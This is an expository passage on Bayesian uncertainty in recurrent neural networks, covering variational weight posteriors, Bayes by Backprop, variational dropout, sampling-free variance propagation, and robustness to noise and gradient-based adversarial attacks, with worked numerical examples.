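# Bayesian uncertainty in recurrent neural networks: variational weight posteriors, input noise and robustness

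## Recurrent networks, weight distributions and the two questions

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is a neural network for sequences such as speech, electrocardiograms or the hourly load on a power grid. It reads the sequence one step at a time and carries forward a vector of numbers, the hidden state, that summarises what came before. Standard training finds one fixed value for each of the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that turn inputs into outputs. The trained network then returns a forecast or a class for any input, including the output of a failing sensor, with no measure of how uncertain its weights are. A Bayesian recurrent network replaces these fixed values with a probability distribution over the weights. Different plausible weights give different predictions for the same input, and the spread of those predictions measures the uncertainty.

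The two questions are whether the uncertainty grows when the input is noisy, and whether these networks stay more accurate under noise and deliberate attack than networks with standard training. Dera, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *TRustworthy Uncertainty Propagation for Sequential Time-Series Analysis in RNNs*, answer yes to both for their own family of networks, TRUST. They also say that earlier work on Bayesian RNNs had done little to examine its uncertainty measures under noise or attack.

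Transformers, which process all positions of a sequence together, have replaced recurrent networks in most language work. In 2026, recurrent networks remain in use mainly for time series of the kind Dera and colleagues list: power consumption, weather and medical signals.

### One set of weights for every step

The simplest recurrent network computes its hidden state by

$$s_t = \tanh(U x_t + W s_{t-1}),$$

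where $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $s_{t-1}$ is the previous state, $U$ and $W$ are weight matrices, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. A further layer turns the last state (or every state) into a prediction. Neither $U$ nor $W$ has an index $t$, because the same matrices serve at every step. With $K$ input features and $H$ hidden units they hold $H(K+H)$ numbers, whether the sequence has ten steps or ten thousand. For training, one unrolls the network into a chain of $T$ identical copies, and each weight then receives $T$ contributions to its gradient, as Fortunato, Blundell and Vinyals (2017), in *Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks*, point out.

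Because the network reuses the same recurrent weight at every step, a small uncertainty about that weight compounds. In a single unit with no tanh and no input after the start, the state after 20 steps is $w^{20}$ times its initial value. About 12% of the initial value remains when $w = 0.90$ and about 36% when $w = 0.95$, so a difference of 0.05 in the weight roughly triples the result. The same compounding makes gradients vanish or explode over long sequences, which is why Dera and colleagues leave the simple RNN out of their experiments and test only gated versions.

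A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the current input and the previous state, that multiplies another vector element by element. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) has a second state, the cell, for longer-term memory. Its forget gate sets how much of the old cell content is kept, its input gate sets how much new content is added, and its output gate sets how much of the cell passes into the hidden state. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has no separate cell. Its reset gate sets how much of the old state goes into a candidate for the new state, and its update gate sets the proportions of the old state and the candidate in the new state. The gates and the new content (the candidate, in a GRU) each have their own weights, so a Bayesian LSTM layer has four matrices of uncertain weights and a Bayesian GRU layer has three.

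### A distribution over the weights

Write $w$ for all the weights together and $D$ for the training data. Standard training looks for the $w$ that makes the data most probable, i.e. that maximises $\log p(D|w)$. The Bayesian approach starts from a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over the weights before any data, here usually a Gaussian centred on zero. Bayes' rule turns it into the posterior, the distribution after the data:

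$$p(w|D) = \frac{p(D|w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D|w)\,p(w)\,dw.$$

The integral over all the weights is intractable because a network has too many of them and its functional form does not lend itself to exact integration, according to *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell et al., 2015). Variational inference replaces the true posterior with a tractable distribution $q(w)$, the variational posterior. The common choice is an independent Gaussian for each weight, with its own mean and standard deviation, which doubles the number of parameters to learn.

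To fit $q$ one needs a measure of how far it lies from its target. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p] = \int q(w)\,\log\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\,dw,$$

which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Nobody can evaluate the divergence from $q$ to the true posterior directly, since that posterior is the unknown. Rearranging Bayes' rule gets round this:

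$$\log p(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D|w)] - \mathrm{KL}[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)]}_{\text{ELBO}} + \mathrm{KL}[q(w)\,\|\,p(w|D)].$$

The left side does not depend on $q$, so raising the first part of the right side lowers the last term, the unknown divergence, by the same amount. That first part is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is the expected fit to the data minus the divergence of $q$ from the prior. We can compute or estimate both of these terms. Some papers, including those by Blundell and colleagues and Dera and colleagues, equivalently minimise the negative ELBO.

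When prior and variational posterior are both Gaussian, the KL term has a closed form, which Graves (2011), in *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks*, writes out. For one weight with posterior $N(\mu, \sigma^2)$ and prior $N(0, 1)$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln\frac{1}{\sigma} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1\right).$$

Suppose training has moved a weight to mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1. Then the KL is $\ln 10 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.09 + 0.01 - 1) = 2.303 - 0.450$, or about 1.85 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). Almost all of this comes from the small standard deviation, and the shift of the mean from 0 to 0.3 adds only 0.045 nats. If the standard deviation had stayed at 0.5, the KL would be 0.36 nats, and at 0.01 it would be 4.15.

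Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, interpret this quantity as the length of the message needed to communicate a noisy weight to someone who already has the prior. Less precise weights need shorter messages, but they add to the expected squared error, which for a given input is the squared error of the mean output plus the variance of the output. Training makes this trade-off for each weight, narrowing its distribution only where the gain in fit exceeds the added message length. If a weight has no influence on the fit, its distribution returns to the prior.

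### Where the method came from

MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, derived error bars for both the weights and the outputs of feedforward (non-recurrent) networks. A year later, Hinton and van Camp's variational scheme gave each weight its own mean and variance, but its exact calculation worked only for networks with a single hidden layer and linear outputs. In 1995 Neal, in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, instead sampled from the posterior itself using hybrid Monte Carlo, a simulation method based on the dynamics of physical systems. This is closer to exact Bayesian inference, but Fortunato and colleagues note that it has proved hard to apply to large networks.

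Graves applied variational weights to a recurrent network. He estimated the expected fit from randomly drawn weights instead of using exact formulas, so the method could be used on almost any architecture. He tested it on a speech recogniser with LSTM layers and 139,536 weights, trained to transcribe phonemes in TIMIT, a standard corpus of spoken sentences. Learning a mean and variance for each weight gave a phoneme error rate of 23.8%, against 27.1% for standard training. Part of that gain came from the noise itself, since weights with a fixed amount of noise reached 25.4%. The best of six versions of a conventional penalty on large weights also reached 25.4%. These figures measure accuracy on ordinary speech, not uncertainty. Graves also found it adequate to use only the most probable weights after training, which discards the spread around them.

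Blundell and colleagues removed a bias from Graves's gradient estimates and named the resulting algorithm Bayes by Backprop. Fortunato and colleagues adapted it to backpropagation through time.

### From disagreement to variance

A prediction for a new input $x^*$ takes every setting of the weights into account, in proportion to its posterior probability:

$$p(y^*|x^*, D) = \int p(y^*|x^*, w)\,p(w|D)\,dw \approx \int p(y^*|x^*, w)\,q(w)\,dw.$$

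This is the predictive distribution, which Blundell and colleagues describe as an ensemble of infinitely many networks. In practice, one either draws a few weight settings from $q$ and runs the network once with each, or uses formulas to carry means and variances through the layers (moment propagation). Most of the experiments report the variance of this distribution, called the predictive variance, as uncertainty. For classification, the predictive variance is a matrix over the classes, and Dera and colleagues use the entry for the predicted class.

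By the law of total variance it splits in two:

$$\mathrm{Var}[y^*] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathrm{Var}(y^*|x^*, w)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_q\big(\mathbb{E}[y^*|x^*, w]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The aleatoric part is the scatter that would remain if one knew the weights exactly, such as measurement noise in the targets. The epistemic part is the variance between the predictions from different weight settings. It reflects uncertainty about which weights are right, and more data can reduce it.

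A network with one hidden unit can illustrate the second part. Let $U = 1$, let the starting state be zero, and let the prediction be the state after three steps. Suppose three draws from the variational posterior give recurrent weights of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1. The input is the sequence (1, 0, 0), a pulse that the network must retain for two steps. The three predictions are 0.18, 0.41 and 0.64. Their mean is 0.41 and their variance is about 0.035, which is the epistemic part. If each network also has a target noise variance of 0.01, the total variance is 0.045, which gives a standard deviation of 0.21.

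Now feed in (0, 0, 1). The pulse arrives at the last step and never passes through the recurrent weight, so all three networks return $\tanh(1) = 0.76$. The epistemic variance is zero and the total falls to 0.01. The weights and their distribution are the same as before. Only the input has changed, and with it the extent to which the answer depends on something the data left open. (Three draws are of course far too few for a real estimate.)

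As Fortunato and colleagues remark, variational methods typically underestimate the uncertainty in the posterior, so estimates of epistemic uncertainty obtained this way tend to be too small.

### Noise and attacks

The plainest disturbance is additive Gaussian noise: an independent random number from $N(0, \sigma^2)$ on each element of the input. How much harm a given $\sigma$ does depends on the size of the signal, so it helps to state the ratio of their powers. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels, is

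$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2},$$

where $x$ is the clean input and $x'$ the disturbed one. For a signal with average power 1, noise of standard deviation 0.1 gives 20 dB and noise of 0.2 gives 14 dB. Lower means noisier.

An adversarial attack replaces chance with calculation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, define adversarial examples as inputs with small but intentionally worst-case changes that lead a model to a wrong answer with high confidence. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) finds such a change in one step:

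$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $J$ is the training loss, $\theta$ the model's parameters, $y$ the true answer and $\epsilon$ the largest change allowed to any input element. Backpropagation computes the gradient with respect to the input as it does for the weights, and each element then moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. This attack is untargeted, meaning it aims for any wrong answer. A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong answer $t$. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the targeted version, which computes the loss for $t$ and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

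The basic iterative method (BIM) takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x'_0 = x, \qquad x'_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x'_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x'_k, y)\big)\Big).$$

The clipping limits each element's change from its original value to at most $\epsilon$. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) credits the refinement to Kurakin and colleagues and reports that it gives better results than the single step. For an attack on a Bayesian network, the loss must account for the weight distribution, and Dera and colleagues use the negative ELBO for $J$. Its KL term does not depend on the input, so only the expected log-likelihood contributes to the attack's gradient.

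Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear unit to explain why calculated changes do much more harm than random ones. Suppose the unit has $n$ weights of average magnitude $m$. If every input element moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output shifts by $\epsilon m n$. For a series of 250 steps with four measurements each, $n = 1000$, so with $m = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$ the output shifts by 1. If the signs are random instead, the contributions mostly cancel, and for weights of equal magnitude the typical shift is $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, about 0.03. Both disturbances have the same SNR, so results under random noise at 20 dB do not predict results under attack at 20 dB, even where both appear on the same axis.

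Training on random noise does little to protect a network against adversarial changes either. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.25$, on pixel values from 0 to 1, to attack a standard classifier of handwritten digits. It misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A similar network, trained with $\epsilon$ randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, still misclassified 86.2%.

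### Why the two questions need separate answers

Robustness is how much of a network's accuracy remains under a disturbance. Growing uncertainty is a rise in the variance of its predictions, and either can occur without the other. A heart monitor that misreads a noisy trace while its predictive variance rises steeply is not robust, but the doctor has a warning and can order another test. A monitor that reads every noisy trace correctly while its variance rises is robust but gives false alarms. The dangerous case is a wrong reading with a small variance, because the doctor has no warning.

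The toy network above can produce that result. If noise changes the input from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0, 1.5), all three weight settings return 0.91 instead of 0.76, and the variance between them is still zero. The epistemic part doesn't change because it depends only on how much the three answers differ, and the noise shifted them all equally. The aleatoric part may not reflect the disturbance either, because it is based on the noise level learned from the training data, which may have come from a sensor that was working properly.

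Training can also make a network more accurate under attack while leaving it overconfident when it is wrong. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained their digit classifier on adversarial examples, its error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence on the images it still got wrong was 81.4%.

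## Learning the weight posterior by sampling

A predictive variance can be no more reliable than the weight distribution used to compute it. Two sampling methods for fitting that distribution are common in the literature on recurrent networks. Bayes by Backprop learns a mean and a standard deviation for each weight. Variational dropout switches units off at random and learns only the means, while the user sets the spread through the dropout rate.

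### One training step

Gradient descent needs the derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Blundell and colleagues obtain these derivatives by keeping the randomness in a separate variable, $\epsilon$, which has no parameters. A training step in a recurrent network then goes as follows.

1. Draw $\epsilon$ from $N(0,1)$ independently for every weight and set $\theta = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$.
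2. Run the network with the weights $\theta$ over a minibatch of truncated sequences, for instance 20 passages of 35 words each.
3. Backpropagate as in standard training. This gives $g$, the gradient of the loss $-\log p(y|\theta,x)$ with respect to $\theta$.
4. Update $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Since $\theta$ changes one for one with $\mu$ and at the rate $\epsilon$ with $\sigma$, the loss has gradient $g$ for the mean and $g\epsilon$ for the standard deviation.

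The KL term adds its own gradients. With the prior $N(0,1)$, its derivatives are $\mu$ and $\sigma - 1/\sigma$, so the full gradients are

$$\Delta_\mu = g + \frac{\mu}{BC}, \qquad \Delta_\sigma = g\,\epsilon + \frac{1}{BC}\Big(\sigma - \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big),$$

where $B$ is the number of minibatches and $C$ the number of pieces into which one cuts each sequence. (Blundell and colleagues actually learn a number $\rho$ and set $\sigma = \log(1+e^{\rho})$, which keeps $\sigma$ positive.)

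If a weight has $\mu = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, a draw of $\epsilon = 1.2$ gives $\theta = 0.42$. If backpropagation then returns $g = 0.5$ and $BC = 1330$, the gradient is 0.5002 for the mean and $0.6 - 0.0074 = 0.5926$ for the standard deviation. A learning rate of 0.01 moves the mean to 0.295 and the standard deviation to 0.094. If $\epsilon$ had been −1.2 with the same $g$, the standard deviation would have grown.

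Single updates are therefore noisy, but they have a systematic part. Where the loss curves upwards around $\mu$, a draw above the mean tends to give a larger $g$ than a draw below it, so $g\epsilon$ is positive on average and the distribution narrows. The KL term widens it again. The two balance when

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = 1 + BC\,h,$$

where $h$ is the average second derivative of the loss on one piece of data. For a standard deviation of 0.1, $BC\,h$ is 99. Twice as much data of the same kind would make it 198, and the standard deviation would fall to 0.071. Epistemic uncertainty ought to shrink in this way, and fastest in the weights that matter most to the fit.

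### One draw and one penalty for the whole sequence

Fortunato and colleagues had to decide when to draw new weights and how heavily to count the KL term, two choices that do not arise in a feedforward network.

The likelihood $p(y_{1:T}|\theta, x_{1:T})$ is the probability of the whole output sequence under a single setting of the weights, so an estimate of its expectation must use the same $\theta$ at every step. Drawing new weights at each step would describe a different model, whose weights fluctuate over time, and would greatly understate the uncertainty in the network's long-range memory. In the earlier example of a single linear unit, suppose $w$ has mean 0.90 and standard deviation 0.05. If one draw is used for all 20 steps, a value one standard deviation from the mean changes the result roughly threefold in either direction. With a new draw at each step, high and low values partly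 cancel, and the typical deviation is only about 25%.

Many sequences are too long to unroll whole, so Fortunato and colleagues cut them into pieces and carry the last hidden state of each piece over to the next. They draw new weights for each minibatch, so in practice the rule of using one draw for a whole sequence holds only within a piece. The hidden state that enters a piece was therefore computed with different weights from those used to process the piece, a compromise the derivation does not cover.

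The ELBO includes the KL penalty for a recurrent weight only once, because the weight is a single unknown number even though it appears $T$ times in the unrolled network. In the message-length terms of Hinton and van Camp, the sender transmits the weight once, however often the receiver uses it. Applying the penalty at every step would raise it from 1.85 nats to about 65 for the example weight over 35 steps, and longer sequences would pull the weights closer to the prior simply because of their length.

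The division by $BC$ follows from working in pieces. The ELBO sets a single KL term against the log-likelihood of the entire training set, while each update sees only one piece of that set. Each update therefore takes a share $1/(BC)$ of the penalty, and over a full pass through the data the shares add up to one. The language-model set-up of Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals (2014), in *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization*, which Fortunato and colleagues adopted, has 929,000 training words and uses 700 of them per update. That makes about 1,330 updates per pass, and without the division the prior would count 1,330 times over. (The loss here is a sum over the words in the piece. Code that averages over words instead must shrink the KL share accordingly.)

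The minibatches need not carry equal shares of the penalty. Blundell and colleagues had good results with a scheme in which the first minibatch of each pass carries about half of it, the second a quarter, and so on. The prior then dominates early in the pass and the data dominate later. Fortunato and colleagues used equal shares.

### A prior with two widths

Both groups replaced the single Gaussian prior with a scale mixture of two Gaussians centred on zero:

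$$p(\theta) = \prod_j \Big[\pi\, N(\theta_j|0,\sigma_1^2) + (1-\pi)\, N(\theta_j|0,\sigma_2^2)\Big].$$

The first component is broad and the second is very narrow. Fortunato and colleagues searched over $\pi$ values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, $\log\sigma_1$ values of 0, −1 and −2, and $\log\sigma_2$ values of −6, −7 and −8. The narrow component has a standard deviation of about 0.0025 when $\log\sigma_2 = -6$.

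The table compares the mixture with a single Gaussian of the same variance, for $\pi = 0.25$, $\sigma_1 = 1$ and $\sigma_2 = 0.0025$. Each entry is the drop in log prior density, in nats, when a weight moves from zero to the value shown.

| Weight | Scale mixture | Single Gaussian (standard deviation 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.8 | 0.0002 |
| 0.3 | 7.1 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 11.6 | 18.0 |

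The single Gaussian penalizes small deviations from zero very little and large weights heavily. With the mixture, nearly all the penalty comes from moving a weight away from zero, and further growth adds fairly little. The prior thus sorts the weights into a group near zero and a group in use. *Short-term bus travel time prediction for transfer synchronization with intelligent uncertainty handling* (2021), which trains its forecaster in the same way, describes the mixture as a probabilistic dropout for this reason.

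The KL divergence to a mixture has no closed form, so the training step estimates it from the same draw, as $\log q(\theta) - \log p(\theta)$. Blundell and colleagues found that this estimate worked no better or worse than an exact formula when one existed. Learning the widths of the prior during training made their results worse. A prior has few parameters and adapts quickly, so it fitted the poor weights of the first few updates and then kept later weights close to them.

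The choice of $\pi$ also affects the uncertainty. Suppose one input channel was inactive throughout training, so that only the KL term determines its weights. With $\pi = 0.25$, the KL term is 0.29 nats per weight for a posterior that matches the narrow component and about 1.39 for one that matches the broad component. If training finds the solution with the lower KL term, these weights end up with a standard deviation of 0.0025, and the predictive variance will barely change when the channel becomes active. With $\pi = 0.75$, the two values swap, and the same solution gives the weights a standard deviation near 1. Tuning $\pi$ for accuracy may therefore also determine how the network responds to an unfamiliar input.

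### Posterior sharpening

Random weights make the gradients noisy, which slows learning. Fortunato and colleagues reduce the noise with posterior sharpening, which uses the current minibatch to improve the draw. They first draw $\varphi$ from the usual $N(\mu,\sigma^2)$ and compute the gradient of the loss at that point, $g_\varphi = -\nabla_\varphi \log p(y|\varphi,x)$. The weights that the network actually uses come from a second draw,

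$$\theta \sim N(\varphi - \eta * g_\varphi,\ \sigma_0^2 I),$$

where $\eta$ holds one learned step size per weight and $*$ multiplies element by element. The posterior thus contains a small gradient step towards weights that suit this particular minibatch.

The step has its own KL cost, because the prior for $\theta$ is $N(\varphi, \sigma_0^2 I)$, without the shift. The loss for a minibatch becomes

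$$-\log p(y|\theta,x) + \mathrm{KL}\big[q(\theta|\varphi,(x,y))\,\|\,p(\theta|\varphi)\big] + \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q(\varphi)\,\|\,p(\varphi)\big].$$

For one weight, the middle term is $(\eta g_\varphi)^2/2\sigma_0^2$. Fortunato and colleagues used $\sigma_0 = 0.02$, so the term is 0.005 nats for a shift of 0.002 and 0.5 nats for a shift of 0.02. To first order, the step improves the log-likelihood by $\eta g_\varphi^2$, so the best step size is $\eta = \sigma_0^2 = 0.0004$. If $\eta$ is more than twice that, the term is larger than the improvement.

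After one pass through the training text, the sharpened network had a perplexity of 227, against 258 for plain Bayes by Backprop (perplexity measures a language model's error, and lower is better). But the gradient $g_\varphi$ requires the correct answers $y$, which are unknown when forecasting. Existing text can still be scored by using its words in the gradient and adding the KL term, which gives an upper bound on the perplexity. Forecasts have to use $N(\mu,\sigma^2)$ instead, so sharpening affects the predictive variance only through the $\mu$ and $\sigma$ that it helped to train.

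### Dropout with one mask per sequence

Ordinary dropout sets a random selection of a network's units to zero at each training step, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. Early attempts to use it on recurrent connections failed. Zaremba and colleagues explained that it disturbs the stored information at every time step, so they applied it only to the connections between layers. In their version, information passes through dropout $L+1$ times in a network with $L$ layers, however many time steps it travels.

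In *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) draw one mask, a list of units to switch off, for each sequence rather than a new one at each step. They apply it at every step, including to the recurrent connections. At a dropout rate of 20%, a unit that feeds only itself would keep its memory intact after 35 steps with probability $0.8^{35}$, about 0.0004, if the mask were redrawn at each step. With a single mask, the probability is 0.8. They also mask input words once per sequence, so if the mask removes the word "the", it removes every "the" in the passage.

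Their justification is the one that requires a single draw in Bayes by Backprop. Switching off a unit is equivalent to setting a row of the weight matrix to zero, so a random mask is a random draw of the weights. The distribution behind it, for row $k$, is

$$q(w_k) = p\,N(0,\delta^2 I) + (1-p)\,N(m_k,\delta^2 I),$$

where $p$ is the dropout rate, $m_k$ the learned row and $\delta$ a small fixed width. The KL divergence to a Gaussian prior reduces approximately to an ordinary penalty on the squared size of $m_k$. Training is therefore standard training with dropout and weight decay, which is why the method is so easy to adopt.

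The posterior it implies is a peculiar one. Leaving aside the tiny $\delta$, each weight is either zero or $m$, with mean $(1-p)m$ and variance $p(1-p)m^2$. The ratio of standard deviation to mean is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}},$$

which is 0.5 at a dropout rate of 20% and 1 at a rate of 50%. Every weight in the matrix has the same ratio, whether the data determine it sharply or say nothing about it, and more data do not lower the ratio unless someone chooses a new rate. (The variance of the predictions can still change, since training can find weights whose outputs agree under different masks.) Gal and Ghahramani chose their rates by grid search for the lowest validation perplexity. For their medium-sized language model this gave 0.2 on the word inputs and recurrent connections and 0.35 on the other inputs and outputs. They note that one could optimise the rate within the variational objective,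 but that practitioners search for it instead. They also left the assessment of the network's uncertainty to future research.

### The Penn Treebank results

All three groups tested their networks on next-word prediction using the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word, so a perplexity of 80 is equivalent to guessing among 80 equally likely words. Language models surpassed these results long ago, but the results remain the best-known comparison of the methods.

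| Two-layer LSTM | Units per layer | Test perplexity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 200 | 114.5 | Zaremba and colleagues |
| Dropout between layers | 650 | 82.1 | Fortunato and colleagues |
| Variational dropout, mean weights | 650 | 79.7 | Gal and Ghahramani |
| Variational dropout, average of 1,000 masks | 650 | 79.0 | Gal and Ghahramani |
| Bayes by Backprop, mean weights | 650 | 75.5 | Fortunato and colleagues |
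| Bayes by Backprop with sharpening | 650 | at most 74.8 | Fortunato and colleagues |

The first row slightly overstates how well the unregularised network performs. Zaremba and colleagues had to shrink it to 200 units per layer to stop it overfitting, and a 650-unit version that Gal and Ghahramani trained with early stopping reached only 121.7. For the network in the second row, Zaremba and colleagues themselves reported 82.7. Part of the gap of about four points between the two Bayesian methods may be due to tuning, because Fortunato and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and its decay for their network, whereas Gal and Ghahramani kept the schedule from the earlier work.

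Fortunato and colleagues obtained the 75.5 by fixing every weight at its posterior mean, so at test time the network was an ordinary LSTM with one value per weight. The gain over dropout therefore comes from the regularising effect of training with random weights and a KL penalty, not from averaging over the posterior. When they did average over posterior samples, the results improved with the number of draws but were not significantly better than with the mean. In the dropout network, averaging over 1,000 masks improved the result by 0.7 points, or 1.1 when each gate had its own mask.

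Averaging helps separately trained networks much more than it helps draws from a single variational posterior. Zaremba and colleagues reduced perplexity from 82.7 with one medium-sized dropout network to 73.3 by averaging five and 72.0 by averaging ten. At least on this task, posterior draws seem to disagree in less useful ways than networks that started from different random weights, which is a concern for methods that estimate uncertainty from that disagreement. The perplexities in the table do not measure uncertainty, but Fortunato and colleagues did test it directly on text in reverse word order.

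The regularisation also helped in a second task, captioning photographs, where the Bayesian LSTM lowered perplexity from 8.3 to 8.1 and raised CIDEr, a score for agreement with human captions, from 89.8 to 96.0. In Gal and Ghahramani's experiments on film reviews, their GRU avoided overfitting and had the lowest error at the end of training, but an unregularised GRU reached a lower error when stopped after the second pass.

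The learned standard deviations also help show which weights the network can do without. Fortunato and colleagues ranked the weights of the trained language model by $|\mu|/\sigma$ and set the lowest to zero. They call this the signal-to-noise ratio, though it is unrelated to input noise. A weight with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1 has a ratio of 3, while one with mean 0.01 and the same standard deviation has a ratio of 0.1, and its sign is uncertain. They could remove about 80% of the weights with little effect on validation perplexity. This is consistent with a prior that holds many weights close to zero. It is also some evidence that the standard deviations carry information about the weights, but not that they are the right size.

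In what Fortunato and colleagues call a naive implementation, the Bayesian network trained at 0.7 times the speed of the original, and the sharpened one, which needs an extra gradient, trained at 0.4 times. A ten-hour run would thus take about 14 hours, or 25 with sharpening.

### The recipe in 2026

The core of the method has hardly changed. In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, Toure and Stephens (2026) draw the weights of their Bayesian LSTM once per batch, cache them across the time steps and count the KL term once per sequence, as Fortunato and colleagues did. They also keep the scale-mixture prior and the formula that makes the standard deviation positive. However, they make each weight matrix a product of two thin random matrices, and they tune the coefficient of the KL term and phase it in gradually. They also average predictions over weight draws, which is necessary to obtain a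 predictive variance. Their LSTM forecasts air pollution in Beijing from 24-hour windows, which are short enough to fit into one unrolling, so the mismatch between draws at the cuts need not arise.

Variational dropout is also still used, sometimes in a reduced form. In *Variational LSTM with Augmented Inputs*, Sapkota, Li and Li (2026) train an LSTM to replace slow simulations of how buildings move in earthquakes and high winds, and they compute 95% intervals from 100 random dropout masks. They restate the rule that each sampled set of weights must be used at every time step, but in their earthquake experiments they apply dropout only to the fully connected layer after the LSTM, so the recurrent weights are fixed. The intervals therefore omit uncertainty about how the network carries information from one step to the next, where small weight errors compound.

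The prior also disappears from the calculation. In the derivation by Sapkota and colleagues, the penalty on the size of the weights is proportional to the noise variance of the training targets. Their targets come from a noise-free simulation, so they set that variance to zero and the penalty vanishes. The spread of the weights then depends only on the dropout rate and the trained values. They use a rate of 20% for both a single oscillator with 150 training records and a six-storey building with 750, so in both networks the standard deviation of each weight in that layer is half its mean.

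## Computing the variance without sampling

A variance estimated from a few weight draws is noisy. Dera and colleagues run the sampling methods 20 times per input, and a variance estimated from 20 roughly Gaussian predictions is typically off by about a third. TRUST avoids sampling by treating each quantity in the network as random, tracking only its mean and covariance, and applying a formula at each operation to get the mean and covariance of the result. A single pass gives both the prediction and its variance. However, the formulas contain approximations, and the resulting errors, unlike sampling error, don't shrink with more computing time.

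### The variance of an inner product

Each hidden unit begins with an inner product, $b = w^\top x$, where $x$ joins the current input and the previous state in one vector. Split both factors into a mean and a deviation, $w = \mu_w + \delta$ and $x = \mu_x + \xi$. Multiplying out gives

$$b = \mu_w^\top\mu_x + \mu_w^\top\xi + \delta^\top\mu_x + \delta^\top\xi.$$

If $w$ and $x$ are independent, the three random parts are uncorrelated and their variances add:

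$$\mathrm{Var}[b] = \underbrace{\mu_w^\top\Sigma_x\,\mu_w}_{\text{uncertain input}} + \underbrace{\mu_x^\top\Sigma_w\,\mu_x}_{\text{uncertain weights}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_w\Sigma_x)}_{\text{both together}}.$$

The uncertain-input part passes on the variance $x$ already has, and would be present even if the network's weights were fixed. This step adds the uncertain-weights part. The trace comes from the product of the two deviations and is usually small. For example, if a single weight has mean 0.9 and variance 0.01, and a single input has mean 0.5 and variance 0.04, the three parts are 0.0324, 0.0025 and 0.0004, which sum to 0.0353.

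At the first time step, the input is a measured number and the starting state is zero, so $\Sigma_x = 0$ and only the weights contribute to the variance. From the second step on, $\Sigma_x$ contains the covariance of the previous state. Two units $i$ and $j$ share their inputs but not their weights, so their covariance is $\mu_{w_i}^\top\Sigma_x\,\mu_{w_j}$. TRUST keeps these terms, so it tracks a full covariance matrix over the hidden units.

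The weight covariance is much simpler. TRUST learns one variance for all the weights that lead from the input to a given unit in a given gate, and another for all those that lead from the previous state. The uncertain-weights part therefore reduces to

$$\sigma_U^2\,\|x_t\|^2 + \sigma_W^2\,\|\mu_{s_{t-1}}\|^2.$$

Bayes by Backprop can keep the variance high for the weights of an idle input channel while reducing it for the others. TRUST cannot do this because all input channels within a unit have the same weight variance.

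### Through an LSTM cell

A curved function of a random number has no simple exact variance. TRUST replaces the curve by its tangent at the mean (a first-order Taylor approximation), which for an activation function $\psi$ gives

$$\mu_s \approx \psi(\mu_b), \qquad \Sigma_s \approx \Sigma_b \odot \big(\psi'(\mu_b)\,\psi'(\mu_b)^\top\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies element by element. For a single unit, the variance is multiplied by the squared slope. The slope of tanh is $1-\tanh^2$, at most 1. The slope of the sigmoid $\sigma$, the function that keeps a gate between 0 and 1, is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, at most 1/4, so a sigmoid gate passes on no more than a sixteenth of the variance it receives.

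Gates also multiply two random vectors element by element. If $f$ and $c$ are uncorrelated, the rule for the product is

$$\Sigma_{f\odot c} = \Sigma_f\odot\Sigma_c + \mathrm{diag}(\mu_f)\,\Sigma_c\,\mathrm{diag}(\mu_f) + \mathrm{diag}(\mu_c)\,\Sigma_f\,\mathrm{diag}(\mu_c),$$

which for single numbers is the inner-product formula again.

An LSTM cell applies these rules in a fixed order, which the table shows for one unit over one time step. The old cell content has mean 1 and variance 0.04. The inner-product rule has already produced four numbers, each with variance 0.1. Their means are 2 for the forget gate, 0 for the input gate, 0.5 for the new content and 1 for the output gate.

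| Quantity | Rule | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget gate $f_t$ | Taylor | 0.881 | 0.0011 |
| Input gate $i_t$ | Taylor | 0.500 | 0.0063 |
| New content $g_t$ | Taylor | 0.462 | 0.0619 |
| Output gate $o_t$ | Taylor | 0.731 | 0.0039 |
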